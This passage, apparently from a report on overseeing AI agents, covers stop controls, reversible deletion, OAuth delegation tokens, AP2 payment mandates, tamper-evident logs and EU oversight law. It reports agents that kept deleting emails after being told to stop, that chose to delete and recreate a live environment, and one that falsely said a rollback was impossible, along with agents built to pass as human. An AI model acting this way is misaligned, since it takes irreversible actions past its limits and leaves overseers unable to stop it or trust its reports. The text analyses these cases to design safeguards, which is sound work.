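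Willison (2026) quotes Yue's post and describes her screenshot of the chat. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, one of which included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to the Mac mini. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that she ended the deletions by killing all the processes on the computer.

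Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports the loss of hundreds of emails. The agent's commands referred to trashing them, so the director may have been able to restore them from the trash folder, but she does not say in her post whether she did.

Yue noticed the problem while it was happening and knew what she wanted the agent to do, but in Sterz and colleagues' terms, she lacked causal power and her messages were pseudo-options. The agent later apologised and promised not to do it again, which gave her little protection because a later compaction could drop the promise just as the first one had dropped her instruction.

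### Amazon's dispute over the cause

According to GeekWire, four people familiar with an interruption in mid-December 2025 told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior employee told the newspaper that the engineers had let the agent resolve the issue without human intervention.

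Amazon blames user error, saying that someone had misconfigured a role (a set of access permissions) and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual work. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. A news report excerpted in Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* adds that Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected.

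The two accounts are partly compatible. The role made the deletion possible, but Kiro chose to delete, if the newspaper's sources are right. Amazon is correct that an engineer with the same role could have done the same damage, but that doesn't show that an engineer would have. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to blame the role, and the newspaper's sources are anonymous. Amazon did not explain in its statement how anyone noticed the change or whether anyone tried to interrupt it, so the case is more useful for understanding permissions than for understanding how to stop an agent.

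Huang (2026) compares the same three incidents in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*. Huang argues that people authorise a task and software checks individual operations, but the harm appears in the outcome, so a record could list 47 approvals without showing what they led to. This fits the reported events at Amazon, where nobody seems to have approved deletion as the way to fix the problem. It fits Replit less well, because an operation-level rule barring the agent from deleting live data would have been enough there.

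### A message to the model or a switch outside it

Yue's messages and Lemkin's warnings could work only if the model read and obeyed them. A switch outside the model stops the work regardless of what the model would have done next. OpenClaw now offers both kinds of stop, by message and by external switch, and its documentation describes how differently they work.

| What the user does | Effect | What can keep running |
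|---|---|---|
| Sends an ordinary message | The model reads it after the current command finishes | The whole run, if the model carries on |
| Clicks "Send now" on a waiting message | OpenClaw interrupts the current command, if it can, and passes on the message | The run, and any background commands |
| Sends `/stop` or a recognised stop phrase | OpenClaw aborts the run | Background commands |
| Shuts down the OpenClaw gateway on the computer | The program that handles the chats and agents ends | Work already handed to other services |

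OpenClaw's *Steering queue* warns that asking an agent in ordinary language to stop does not confirm that it has stopped. If the agent has started several commands in parallel, it receives the message only after all of them finish. The page describes a later version of OpenClaw than the one Yue used, so it does not establish why her messages failed. They may have been held until the run ended, or the model may have read them and carried on.

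Tom's Hardware reported that readers told Yue OpenClaw already treated a plain "stop" as a command. If they were right, she had a working stop command but used the wrong words, much as Lemkin had a working rollback that he didn't know about. Within days, OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the recognised phrases. The current list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* covers all three of her orders.

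The software recognises these phrases only when they make up the whole message. "Stop deleting my email" is not on the list, so it would go to the model as an ordinary message. If the software instead matched every message containing "stop", a request to add a bus stop to a map would abort the run. A button labelled "Stop" avoids the problem, provided it is on the device the user is holding.

### What a working stop has to do

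The stop signal first has to reach the computer where the agent is running. Yue sent the agent chat messages from her phone, but the control that worked was on a machine elsewhere. An agent that runs in a company's data centre needs a remote off switch, because its user cannot get to the machine.

When an agent is already deleting data, a stop has to interrupt the current action as well as prevent the next one. If a command is deleting 10,000 emails in a loop, a stop that waits for the command to finish won't save any of them.

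A stop control has to cover everything the agent has started. A command may still be running in the background after the agent's turn has ended, and a job may be queued to run at midnight. OpenClaw's instructions for killing a background command tell the user to ask the agent to do it, so the stop depends on the model. Sub-agents add more processes to find. In Claude Code, one key combination cancels the current response, and a second, pressed twice within three seconds, kills background sub-agents. This gives users fine control, but someone in a hurry may press only the first and leave the sub-agents running.

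Finally, the stop should leave the system in a known state. Suppose an agent moves 500 files by copying each one and then deleting the original, and the user stops it halfway. She needs to know which files exist in two places and which in one. A database can group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do, but an agent that works across email, files and a website has no such guarantee. Stopping can also make things worse. If an agent has deleted an environment and is about to recreate it, an immediate stop leaves nothing running.

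Knowing the system's state also matters for the repair, since Knight's staff made their losses worse by removing working code before they understood the fault. The agent's own report is a poor guide to that state, as Lemkin found when he asked about the rollback. A list of completed actions from the email service or the database would be more reliable.

### Deletions before the stop takes effect

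The harm an agent does before it stops depends on its speed and on three delays:

harm before a stop = action rate × (time to notice + time to respond + time to take effect)

Suppose an agent deletes 5 emails a second. Its user needs 20 seconds to notice and 10 to find the stop button, and the stop takes 5 seconds to work. She loses 5 × 35 = 175 emails.

At 5 deletions a second, a stop button that worked instantly would save only 25 emails, while an alert that cut the time to notice from 20 seconds to 5 would save 75. Limiting the agent to one deletion a second would reduce the loss to 35 emails without anyone reacting faster. For Yue, the longest delay was probably the last one, between telling the agent to stop and the agent stopping. At least two minutes passed between her first message and her last, enough time to delete 600 emails at the same rate.

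Suppose the stop misses a background command that makes one of the five deletions each second, and the user discovers ten minutes later that it is still running. By then it will have deleted another 600 emails, bringing the total to 775.

The formula also assumes that harm builds gradually. But a single database command can delete thousands of records, and then even an instant stop comes too late. For actions like that, the only protection is to prevent the command from running or make its effects reversible.

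### Making deletion reversible

If deleted data can be recovered, a person can have days instead of seconds to notice a mistake. Stopping the agent quickly also matters less, as long as the agent cannot destroy the means of recovery too.

Replit's main change was to separate test data from live data. The project editor now uses a development database and the published app uses another, so an agent that deletes everything during development destroys only test records. SaaStr says this would have prevented its loss. The separation protects live data less when the developer publishes a change, because new code can still damage the live records it handles.

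Snapshots, which are saved copies of a system at one moment, let the owner restore data if an agent deletes live data. If the last snapshot was taken at 2:00 and the agent deletes the database at 2:50, the owner loses 50 minutes of new records, or 300 orders for a shop that takes six a minute. The loss grows if nobody notices until the evening, because restoring the 2:00 snapshot also discards the good work done since then. Replit's rollback, for instance, discards every later change, whether the user or the agent made it.

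Delayed deletion avoids that problem because the user can restore only the deleted items. The email service moves a deleted message to the trash and erases it weeks later, and the user can restore it in the meantime. The agent therefore needs permission to move messages to the trash but not to empty it.

Staging changes means that the agent prepares its work somewhere harmless before any of it takes effect. Yue asked for this when she requested a list of suggestions, but the restriction existed only in the conversation. If the agent's account had been able to label emails but not delete them, losing the instruction would have led to nothing worse than some unwanted labels. Staging can also mean deleting ten emails first and waiting a day before deleting the rest.

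None of these methods can recall a message that someone has already read, and a payment comes back only if the bank or the recipient cooperates. Restoring a snapshot may add to the damage. If an agent pays a supplier at 2:30 and the owner restores the 2:00 database, her records no longer show the payment, and the agent might make it again. A short delay before an email or payment goes out helps, because the user can cancel it during that time. Rebuilding an environment also cannot give customers back the 13 hours of use they lost in Amazon's outage.

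### What the companies changed

Besides separating the databases, Replit added one-click restore and gave its agent access to the recovery documentation. It also announced a planning mode in which users can discuss a project with the agent without risking changes. SaaStr welcomed this mode but doubted it would enforce a freeze. The database separation seems the strongest of these changes because it works even if the agent ignores every instruction and the user never reads the documentation.

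OpenClaw's new stop phrases make a stop take effect sooner if the user happens to choose one of them. They don't prevent an instruction from disappearing during compaction, which is how Yue's problem began.

Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. This addresses the cause Amazon identified, because a second engineer may notice that a role is too broad. Reviewers could tire, as people do with approval prompts, but requests for access should be much rarer than requests to run a command. Access review does not control what an agent does with a legitimate role, so an agent with permission to rebuild an environment could still rebuild it at the wrong time.

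## Signed permissions and records for agents that act in a user's name

After an outage like Amazon's, investigators have to find out whether a person or an agent made the change that caused it. The system's log may not show this, because an agent often works through its user's account. If an agent signs in to an airline's website with a traveller's password and cancels her flight, the airline's log records the cancellation as hers. The entry would look the same if she had cancelled the flight herself, or if a thief had used her password.

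An auditor who wants to reconstruct the cancellation needs to know:

- which agent acted;
- for whom it acted;
- what limits it was under;
- which intermediaries passed the task on;
- what effect the action had.

The airline's log records the effect and the account holder, but nothing about the agent, its limits or the chain of instructions.

Part of the problem is how developers use OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one service limited access to her account at another. For example, she can let a calendar read her airline bookings. The calendar receives a token, a piece of data that it presents instead of her password. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that when developers apply OAuth to agents without modifying it, either the agent reuses the user's own token and appears to be the user, or it gets a permanent key with far more access than it needs.

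### Tokens that name the agent

An OAuth extension called token exchange offers a better record. A program exchanges the token it holds for a new one to use with the next system in the chain. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes two kinds of new token. With an impersonation token, the airline cannot tell the agent from the traveller, but a delegation token names both the traveller and the agent acting for her.

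For the flight to Lisbon, the main contents of a delegation token might look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "traveller@example.com",
  "aud": "https://airline.example",
  "scope": "search book",
  "act": {
    "sub": "booking-sub-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
  }
}
```

The first line names the traveller, the second names the airline as the system that may accept the token, and the third lists what the holder may do. The `act` field names the sub-agent as the current actor, and a second `act` field nested inside it names the orchestrator, which had the task before. An impersonation token would have no `act` field, so the airline's log would again show only the traveller.

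The chain is more useful after an incident than during one. Under the standard, a service must ignore the earlier actors, whose names are "informational only", when deciding whether to allow an action. An airline that distrusted an orchestrator could see its name in the token but should not refuse the booking for that reason.

The airline also has to trust whoever issued the token, because the issuer records each handover. This is simple inside one company, where a single server can issue every token, but much harder when the orchestrator and the sub-agent belong to different firms. According to *AI Identity*, no production-ready standard lets every service in such a chain trace the authority back to the person who gave it.

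Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) say that the existing standard lacks common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating the chain of actors. Their draft, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, proposes six ways to do this. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent agents across several types of token. Both documents are drafts that may never become standards, and anyone can submit such a draft to the internet's standards body.

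### Narrowing permissions along the chain

Each exchange can also reduce what the next agent may do. The orchestrator might be able to read and change both the traveller's calendar and her airline bookings, while the sub-agent needs only to read the calendar and make a booking.

The orchestrator has to request tokens carefully because, as Jones and colleagues explain, a request for several permissions at several services covers every combination of them. If the orchestrator requests one token with "read" and "write" for the calendar and the airline, the sub-agent gets four rights, including the right to change the calendar. Requesting a separate token for each service avoids this. The standard allows narrower tokens but leaves the policy to whoever runs the issuing server, so a careless operator can pass on every permission.

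A short token lifetime also limits the damage, and the token in the standard's main example expires after one minute. But cancelling the first token does not necessarily cancel the tokens derived from it, because the standard does not link them. Suppose the traveller withdraws the orchestrator's access at 2:00, and the sub-agent holds a token that is valid until 3:00. Unless the operator has added a way to pass on the cancellation, the sub-agent can keep booking for an hour, just as background commands can keep running when a stop control misses them.

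In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) recommend setting permissions first for resources, such as files, databases and websites, because ordinary software can enforce a rule that a folder is read-only. Such a rule is harder to write for a task like "draft a financial report". They consider plain-language instructions too ambiguous to be the only safeguard, since people and models can interpret a term like "sensitive data" differently.

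South and colleagues propose a compromise in which a language model translates the user's wishes into formal rules that she then approves. In their example, she allows access to a project's directories but not to the financial folders. The model lists the project's files and blocks a folder called "financials2023". This seems better than asking about every file, since she reviews one list before she gets tired. But if another folder of accounts is called "board pack", the model may leave it open, and she has to notice that it is missing from the blocked list. South and colleagues leave the reliability of the translation to future work.

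### Buying a $199 shoe under a $200 limit

A permission to "book" or "buy" does not show which purchase the user wanted. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds signed documents about the purchase. More than 60 firms supported its launch in September 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. In April 2026 Google released version 0.2, which covers purchases made while the user is away, and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards.

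AP2 relies on digital signatures and hashes. A signature is a value that a program computes from a document and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the document and that nobody has changed it since. A hash is a short fingerprint of a document, and it changes if the document changes.

The sample in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is a limited-edition gold sneaker that costs $199, with a payment limit of $200. If the user is present, the purchase works like this:

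1. The agent assembles an order, and the shop signs it. The signed order contains the shoe, the price and the terms, which include 30-day returns.
2. The agent prepares two documents, called mandates. The checkout mandate approves the order and the payment mandate approves the payment.
3. A screen outside the agent's control shows the user both mandates. She confirms, for example with a fingerprint, and the software behind the screen signs them.
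4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the firm that holds her card details, such as a digital wallet. The wallet checks it and issues a payment token for this purchase.
5. The shop receives the token and the checkout mandate, checks that the mandate matches its order, and starts the payment.
6. The shop and its payment processor return signed receipts.

The payment mandate contains the amount, the shop, the card and a hash of the order, so the wallet doesn't need a list of what she bought. If she disputes the purchase, the hash shows which order the payment was for.

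A user who is away cannot approve an order that does not exist yet, so she signs "open" mandates beforehand that set conditions for it. The sample allows the agent to buy one shoe from one shop for at most $200 within an hour, and it includes the key of the only agent that may use the permission. Once the agent has an order, it signs the final, "closed" mandates with that key.

| Document | Signed by, user present | Signed by, user absent | Main recipients |
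|---|---|---|---|
| Order for $199 | Shop | Shop | Agent |
| Conditions, including the $200 limit | Not needed | User, in advance | Shop and wallet, each for its own part |
| Final checkout mandate | User | Agent | Shop |
| Final payment mandate | User | Agent | Wallet and payment processor |
| Receipts | Shop and processor | Shop and processor | Agent; the wallet also gets the payment receipt |

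The wallet would have to refuse the payment if the price had risen to $205, and the shop would have to refuse the checkout if the agent had put a different shoe in the order. As with the limits on brokers' orders, a separate system enforces what a person decided in advance. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary software, not a language model, to make these checks. The protocol treats the shopping agent itself as a potential attacker, on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent malicious text from taking over an agent.

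### What a valid signature proves

A valid set of documents proves that the holders of certain keys approved a specific order and that the order met the recorded conditions. That would settle some disputes. For example, if the shop sent a red shoe, the user could show that the shop had signed an order for a gold one.

It does not prove that the agent chose well. The same shoe might have cost $150 at another shop, and a manipulated agent could have ignored that offer. Agents may still make poor purchases under AP2, which is designed to limit the loss.

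It also doesn't prove that the user understood what she approved. The agent drafts the mandates, so if it picked the wrong size, the only safeguard is her noticing the mistake on the confirmation screen. People who approve dangerous commands by reflex may approve the wrong shoe size the same way. A user who is away never sees the final order. None of the conditions that AP2 currently defines covers return policies, so the shop's signed order could rule out refunds and still satisfy every condition in the sample.

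The protocol allows new types of condition, and a shop that doesn't recognise one must treat it as unmet. If the traveller's mandate required a refundable fare and the airline's software could not check this, the agent could not buy the ticket unless she came back to approve it. This is a sensible default, but the agent saves her less time if she often has to come back.

The user's "signature" may not be her own, either, because AP2 allows the company that provides the agent to sign for her once she has agreed on a screen the company controls. The sample in the documentation appears to use this arrangement, judging by the label on its signing key. In that case, the shop can verify only the company's assurance that she consented. The company must keep the key away from the agent, but it would be in an awkward position in any dispute about whether its own screen was clear.

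The $200 limit also applies separately to each use of the permission. If a faulty agent approved five orders for $199 each before any receipt came back, the user could owe $995. AP2 requires a part of the agent's software outside the language model to prevent this, and protects the receipts from interference by the model. Wallets and payment networks can reject the extra mandates but don't have to.

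For longer chains, the current version of AP2 also does not cover an agent that passes its mandate to another agent, as the orchestrator does with the flight, or specify how long firms must keep the documents and how an adjudicator would obtain and use them. AP2 can therefore supply evidence about a purchase, but it does not determine who pays for a bad one.

### Who writes the log

A signed order covers only one step, so an auditor needs an audit log to reconstruct a whole task. It matters a great deal who writes that log. The traces that web agents show their users come largely from the agents themselves, and an agent's account can be false, as when the agent at Replit reported that a rollback was impossible.

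Suppose the sub-agent buys the 240-euro ticket without a checked bag. Three systems could have recorded it:

| Log written by | Possible entry | What the log may lack |
|---|---|---|
| The sub-agent | "Booked a flight with a checked bag" | Anything the agent misreports or leaves out |
| A gateway that relays the agent's web requests | Request for the basic fare, 240 euros | The agent's reasons, and any action that bypasses the gateway |
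| The airline | Ticket issued, no bag | What the traveller asked for, and the fares the agent passed over |

The gateway's log is better evidence of what the agent did, because the agent cannot change an entry by describing its work differently. The agent's own log is still worth keeping because it may record why the agent chose that fare, and its contradiction with the other two would show the auditor where to look. South and colleagues suggest that a delegation token could include the address of a log, so that the services an agent visits can add entries.

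An outside log can still be altered later, by an employee who wants to hide a mistake or by an intruder. Hash chaining makes this detectable. Each entry gets a hash computed from its own text and the hash before it:

hash of entry n = H(text of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

In a hash-chained log of five entries, changing the second entry changes its hash and every hash after it. An auditor who saved the fifth hash before the change can recompute the chain and see that the new fifth hash doesn't match.

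The copy has to be somewhere the log's owner cannot change it. Otherwise, the owner can change the second entry, recompute the hashes from that point on and present a consistent chain. If the system sends the latest hash to an outside party once an hour, the owner can still rewrite the entries made since the last copy went out.

Chaining also can't reveal an action that nobody logged or an entry that was false when it was written. If the agent makes five bookings and the gateway records four, the four entries still form a valid chain. To find the missing booking, the auditor has to compare the log with someone else's records, such as the airlines' five receipts. This is one reason receipts signed by the shop and the processor are valuable.

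### Identifiers for agents

Tokens and logs can identify an agent only if it has an identifier that others recognise. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues proposed giving one to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with an instance could then look up information about it, and an investigator would know whom to contact after an incident. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper led by Alan Chan, includes identifiers in a wider set of shared systems outside the agents. These systems would attribute actions to agents and their users, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm.

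Chan also worked on the framework of South and colleagues, which implements the idea with three linked tokens. The first identifies the user, as an ordinary login does. The second identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations. The user signs the third, which refers to the other two and specifies what the agent may do and until when. A service that receives the tokens can check that it is dealing with an AI agent, which user the agent acts for, and whether that user permitted the action.

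The agent's description could help explain mistakes and prevent some of them. In an example from the paper, a doctor's agent logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The records include a video assessment, but the agent can read only text. It recommends a diagnosis and adds a standard note that it did not use all the information, but the doctor overlooks the note. If the portal had received a description listing this limitation, it could have requested human review of the video. This works only if the description is accurate, and the developer may not know all of the agent's limitations.

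Identifiers also create a privacy problem. If an agent shows the same identity to a pharmacy, a bank and a political party, those organisations could combine their records into a detailed picture of its user. A central login provider could build a similar picture without their help, because services contact it to check tokens. South and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest credentials that services can verify without relying on a single provider, and that let the agent reveal only the relevant parts. They add that such credentials still need work on functions that existing logins handle well, such as withdrawing access.

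Revealing less helps, but the remaining data can still link a person's activities. If an agent uses the same public key at ten shops, the shops can match their records of its user even if none of them learns her name. The agent could use a new key for each purchase, but after a serious incident someone must be able to connect the key to a person, or the auditor cannot establish for whom the agent acted. Privacy then depends largely on who holds that connection and when they may disclose it. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests that identifiers are most warranted where an agent could have a large impact, such as when it makes payments or contacts people. Limiting them to those uses would leave much everyday browsing out of the records.

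Another objection is that identifiers could let a few large companies decide whose agents may use the internet. A shop that accepts mandates signed by agent providers has to decide which providers to trust. It will probably start with the biggest, which would shut out a small developer or a person who runs an agent at home. In AP2's alternative, an issuer gives the user a credential that works with many agents. This removes the need to approve every agent provider, but it gives power to the issuers instead.

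South and colleagues point out that websites already block automated visitors indiscriminately, and that identification would let them admit agents acting for verified people. This argument is convincing for a shop that wants the extra customers, but less so for a service that would rather keep people on its own pages, because reliable identification would also make it easier to turn away a competitor's agents.

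### What agents in use disclose

Deployed agents do not yet work as these proposals describe. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 prominent agents published in February 2026, found that most did not disclose by default that they were AI. Some web-browsing agents were built to bypass anti-bot measures by imitating human visitors. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent instead signed its web requests so that websites could check where they came from. Such a signature identifies the company's agent, but not the user or the limits the user set.

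The Index relied on public information and correspondence with developers, so it may have missed undocumented practices. There is also little evidence that users keep their own records, since few of the developers Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed said they did.

Official guidance is at an early stage. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a non-binding concept paper on identity and authorization for software and AI agents. It proposed a project to demonstrate how organisations could apply existing standards, including OAuth, and asked for comments on how to identify agents, delegate authority to them and link logged actions to them.

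In October 2026 Meta and the software company Sierra announced the Personal Agent Protocol, with partners that include Walmart, Shopify and Stripe. The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol* reports that an agent could visit a business as a guest, or its user could sign in and grant it read-only or write access. Businesses would be able to recognise the agent and set their own limits on it. The partners have not yet published the first specification, and they list finer permissions only as a possible addition. Until those exist, a customer who wants an agent to correct her delivery address might have to give it write access that also lets it change her order.

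## European law: a required overseer and a score from another firm

Signed records can show which system took a step, but not which firm is responsible for it. The European Union's highest court faced that question in December 2023, in a case that didn't involve an AI agent. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA calculates a score that predicts how likely a person is to repay, based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved.

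OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the individual factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union for a ruling, which it gave in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023).

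### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing. It applies under three conditions, and the Court of Justice found that SCHUFA's score met all of them.

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble says a decision "may include a measure" and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The court considered this broad enough to include a calculated score.
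2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was profiling, which means evaluating a person automatically from personal data.
3. The decision must have legal effects on the person or affect her similarly significantly. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

The score is therefore itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, even though the bank formally decides on the loan.

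The court also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. OQ could not then demand that SCHUFA explain the logic behind her score, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything. The bank might owe her an explanation, but it generally doesn't have the information to give one. By splitting the work, two firms could avoid a duty that a single firm doing all of it would have.

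After the ruling, an agency may produce such a score only if it is necessary for a contract with the person being scored, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or that person has explicitly consented. The safeguards include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the result. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case then went back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

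A bank employee who signs each refusal lacks what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, because she cannot see how the score was produced, even though she looks like a human in the loop. The judgment puts duties on the scoring firm, which does have that access.

The same reasoning could apply to agents. Suppose a landlord's AI agent sends applicants' details to another firm's screening service and recommends refusing everyone who scores below 60. If the landlord almost always follows the recommendation, the screening firm has probably made an automated decision about each applicant, regardless of who issues the refusal.

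The ruling's scope is less clear, because the court gave no threshold for "draws strongly". If a bank refuses 98 of every 100 people with low scores, the ruling plainly applies, but at 60 of 100 a lawyer could argue either way. The same calculation could be a decision at one bank and an input at another, and the credit agency may not know how each customer uses its scores. Article 22 also concerns significant decisions about people, so it doesn't help a traveller whose agent bought a ticket without a checked bag. The rule may also change. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that they are still under negotiation.

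### What the overseer must be able to do

The GDPR gives the affected person a right to human intervention. The EU's AI Act instead requires a human overseer from the start, but only for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in certain products and AI intended for use in eight sensitive areas, among them employment, education, law enforcement and essential services such as credit.

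Article 14 sets the standard for oversight. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a high-risk system must reach its user in a form that enables the overseer, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and address anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
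- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Most of the list corresponds to what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access and causal power. The "safe state" detail is useful for agents because a stop that leaves 500 files half moved would not satisfy it. A chat message that the model can fail to follow would hardly count as a stop procedure either.

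The item on automation bias is weaker because it requires only that overseers be aware of the bias. Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions did not prevent it, so an overseer can know about the bias and still show it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, adds that the Act focuses on the firm that supplies the system and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For example, a warning about over-reliance in the supplier's manual won't help an overseer much if her employer gives her 400 cases a day.

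### The provider, the deployer and the firm between them

The Act divides responsibilities between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system "under its authority", according to the definition quoted in Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*. People who use AI for purely personal purposes are not deployers, so the traveller has no duties under the Act.

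The European Commission's *Article 26* page is the source for the deployer's duties below, and Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* is the source for the provider's duty to keep logs.

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Designs the system so that people can oversee it; builds in safeguards or specifies ones for the deployer | Assigns people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
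| Operation | Explains the system's use and limits | Follows the instructions and monitors the system |
| Danger | Takes corrective action | Suspends use and informs the provider or distributor and the authorities |
| Logs | Keeps the automatic logs under its control | Keeps the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |

The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short compared with some disputes. The Hesse commissioner took more than 19 months to reject OQ's complaint, and a deployer that deleted its logs after six months would no longer have had them. However, the Act also requires the period to suit the system's purpose, which may mean keeping logs longer. Deployers must also keep only the logs "under their control", so their records may end where another firm's system begins.

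Suppose an employer uses a recruitment agent from firm A, and the agent sends CVs to a rating service from firm B. Each party's duties depend on how B's service became involved.

If A built the service into its product, A is the provider of the whole and the employer is the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 25* page says that A and B must then agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that A needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. A 2026 amendment made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine.

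If the employer connected the service itself, it may be the deployer of two high-risk systems and need competent oversight of both. It may instead have become a provider, which happens when someone changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk, for instance by using a general text-rating tool to rank job applicants. B would then have to supply documentation, explain known failures and allow technical access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its tool must not be turned into a high-risk system. An employer that ignored such a clause would have a provider's duties without the information needed to fulfil them.

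The Act fits worst when the agent found B's service on its own during a run. The employer then has no contract through which to obtain B's logs, and B may not know that its rating affects a job application. The employer presumably remains responsible as the deployer, because the agent acts under its authority. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, says that real chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the Act's fixed roles suggest.

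SCHUFA would also be hard to classify under the AI Act, which assigns roles according to who sold the system and who uses it. A bank that receives only a number could argue that SCHUFA operates the system and should therefore supply the overseer. But SCHUFA's overseer would not see the loan application, and the bank's employee would not see the calculation. The Court of Justice could avoid this problem by asking which step determined the outcome. The Act's approach works well for a packaged product but less well for a service that answers one query at a time.

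### Rules that start in 2027, with the details still in draft

Nobody has to comply with Articles 14, 25 or 26 yet. They were due to apply to systems in the sensitive areas from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force a week earlier and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 in the sensitive areas and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The law's stated reasons are delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

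Systems on the market before those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It is unclear how this will work for agents. If a firm replaces the model behind its agent every few months, each replacement may be a significant design change, or the firm may claim that it only improved a component.

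The first official guidance, the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026), appeared in May and covers which systems are high-risk. Arthur Cox, a law firm, reports that adding a human overseer does not take a system out of the high-risk category, since human involvement doesn't change what the system is for. According to Hogan Lovells, another law firm, a general-purpose agent could count as high-risk if its documentation does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Many agent developers would then have to choose between banning those uses and meeting Article 14.

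The Commission also has to issue guidelines on the oversight duties. In September, the German standards body DIN put on sale a draft European standard, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which covers terminology, requirements and guidance for human oversight and is meant mainly for providers. A companion draft covers logging, and *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) described it in June as open for comment and not final. The Omnibus lists "Agentic AI" under emerging technologies in its codes for the bodies that will inspect high-risk systems.

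### Did 1,411 professionals correct a biased adviser?

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, has tested whether overseers prevent discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants. The participants added up numbers for five minutes, to represent job performance, and chose how much borrowed money to return, to represent repaying a loan.

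The researchers then trained two kinds of model to predict who would do well. The "generic" model used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while the "fair" one left out the last two. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between the two applicants in 12 pairs. Some had no AI advice, while the others saw a grade for every characteristic and an overall grade, and knew whether their model could lead them to discriminate.

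| Advice | Professionals | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 460 | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair model | 474 | No clear bias | Bias remained |
| Generic model | 477 | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

Whether or not the advice was biased, the professionals followed it in about 55% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This small but consistent influence was enough to turn a preference for women into a preference for men.

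The professionals therefore often overrode the generic model, but their overrides didn't target its discrimination. Gaudeul and colleagues call the problem algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. People overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences. Article 14's warning to overseers about relying too much on AI would not have helped with that.

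The experiment gave participants much of what Article 14 lists. They had an explanation of each grade, a warning about discrimination and complete freedom to override. But they lacked a reason to care about fairness, because their pay depended on how well the chosen applicant performed. Following either model would have earned most of them more money. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they saw their role as representing their employer's perspective, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override. The participants seem not to have met Sterz and colleagues' condition of fitting intentions, which has no equivalent in Article 14.

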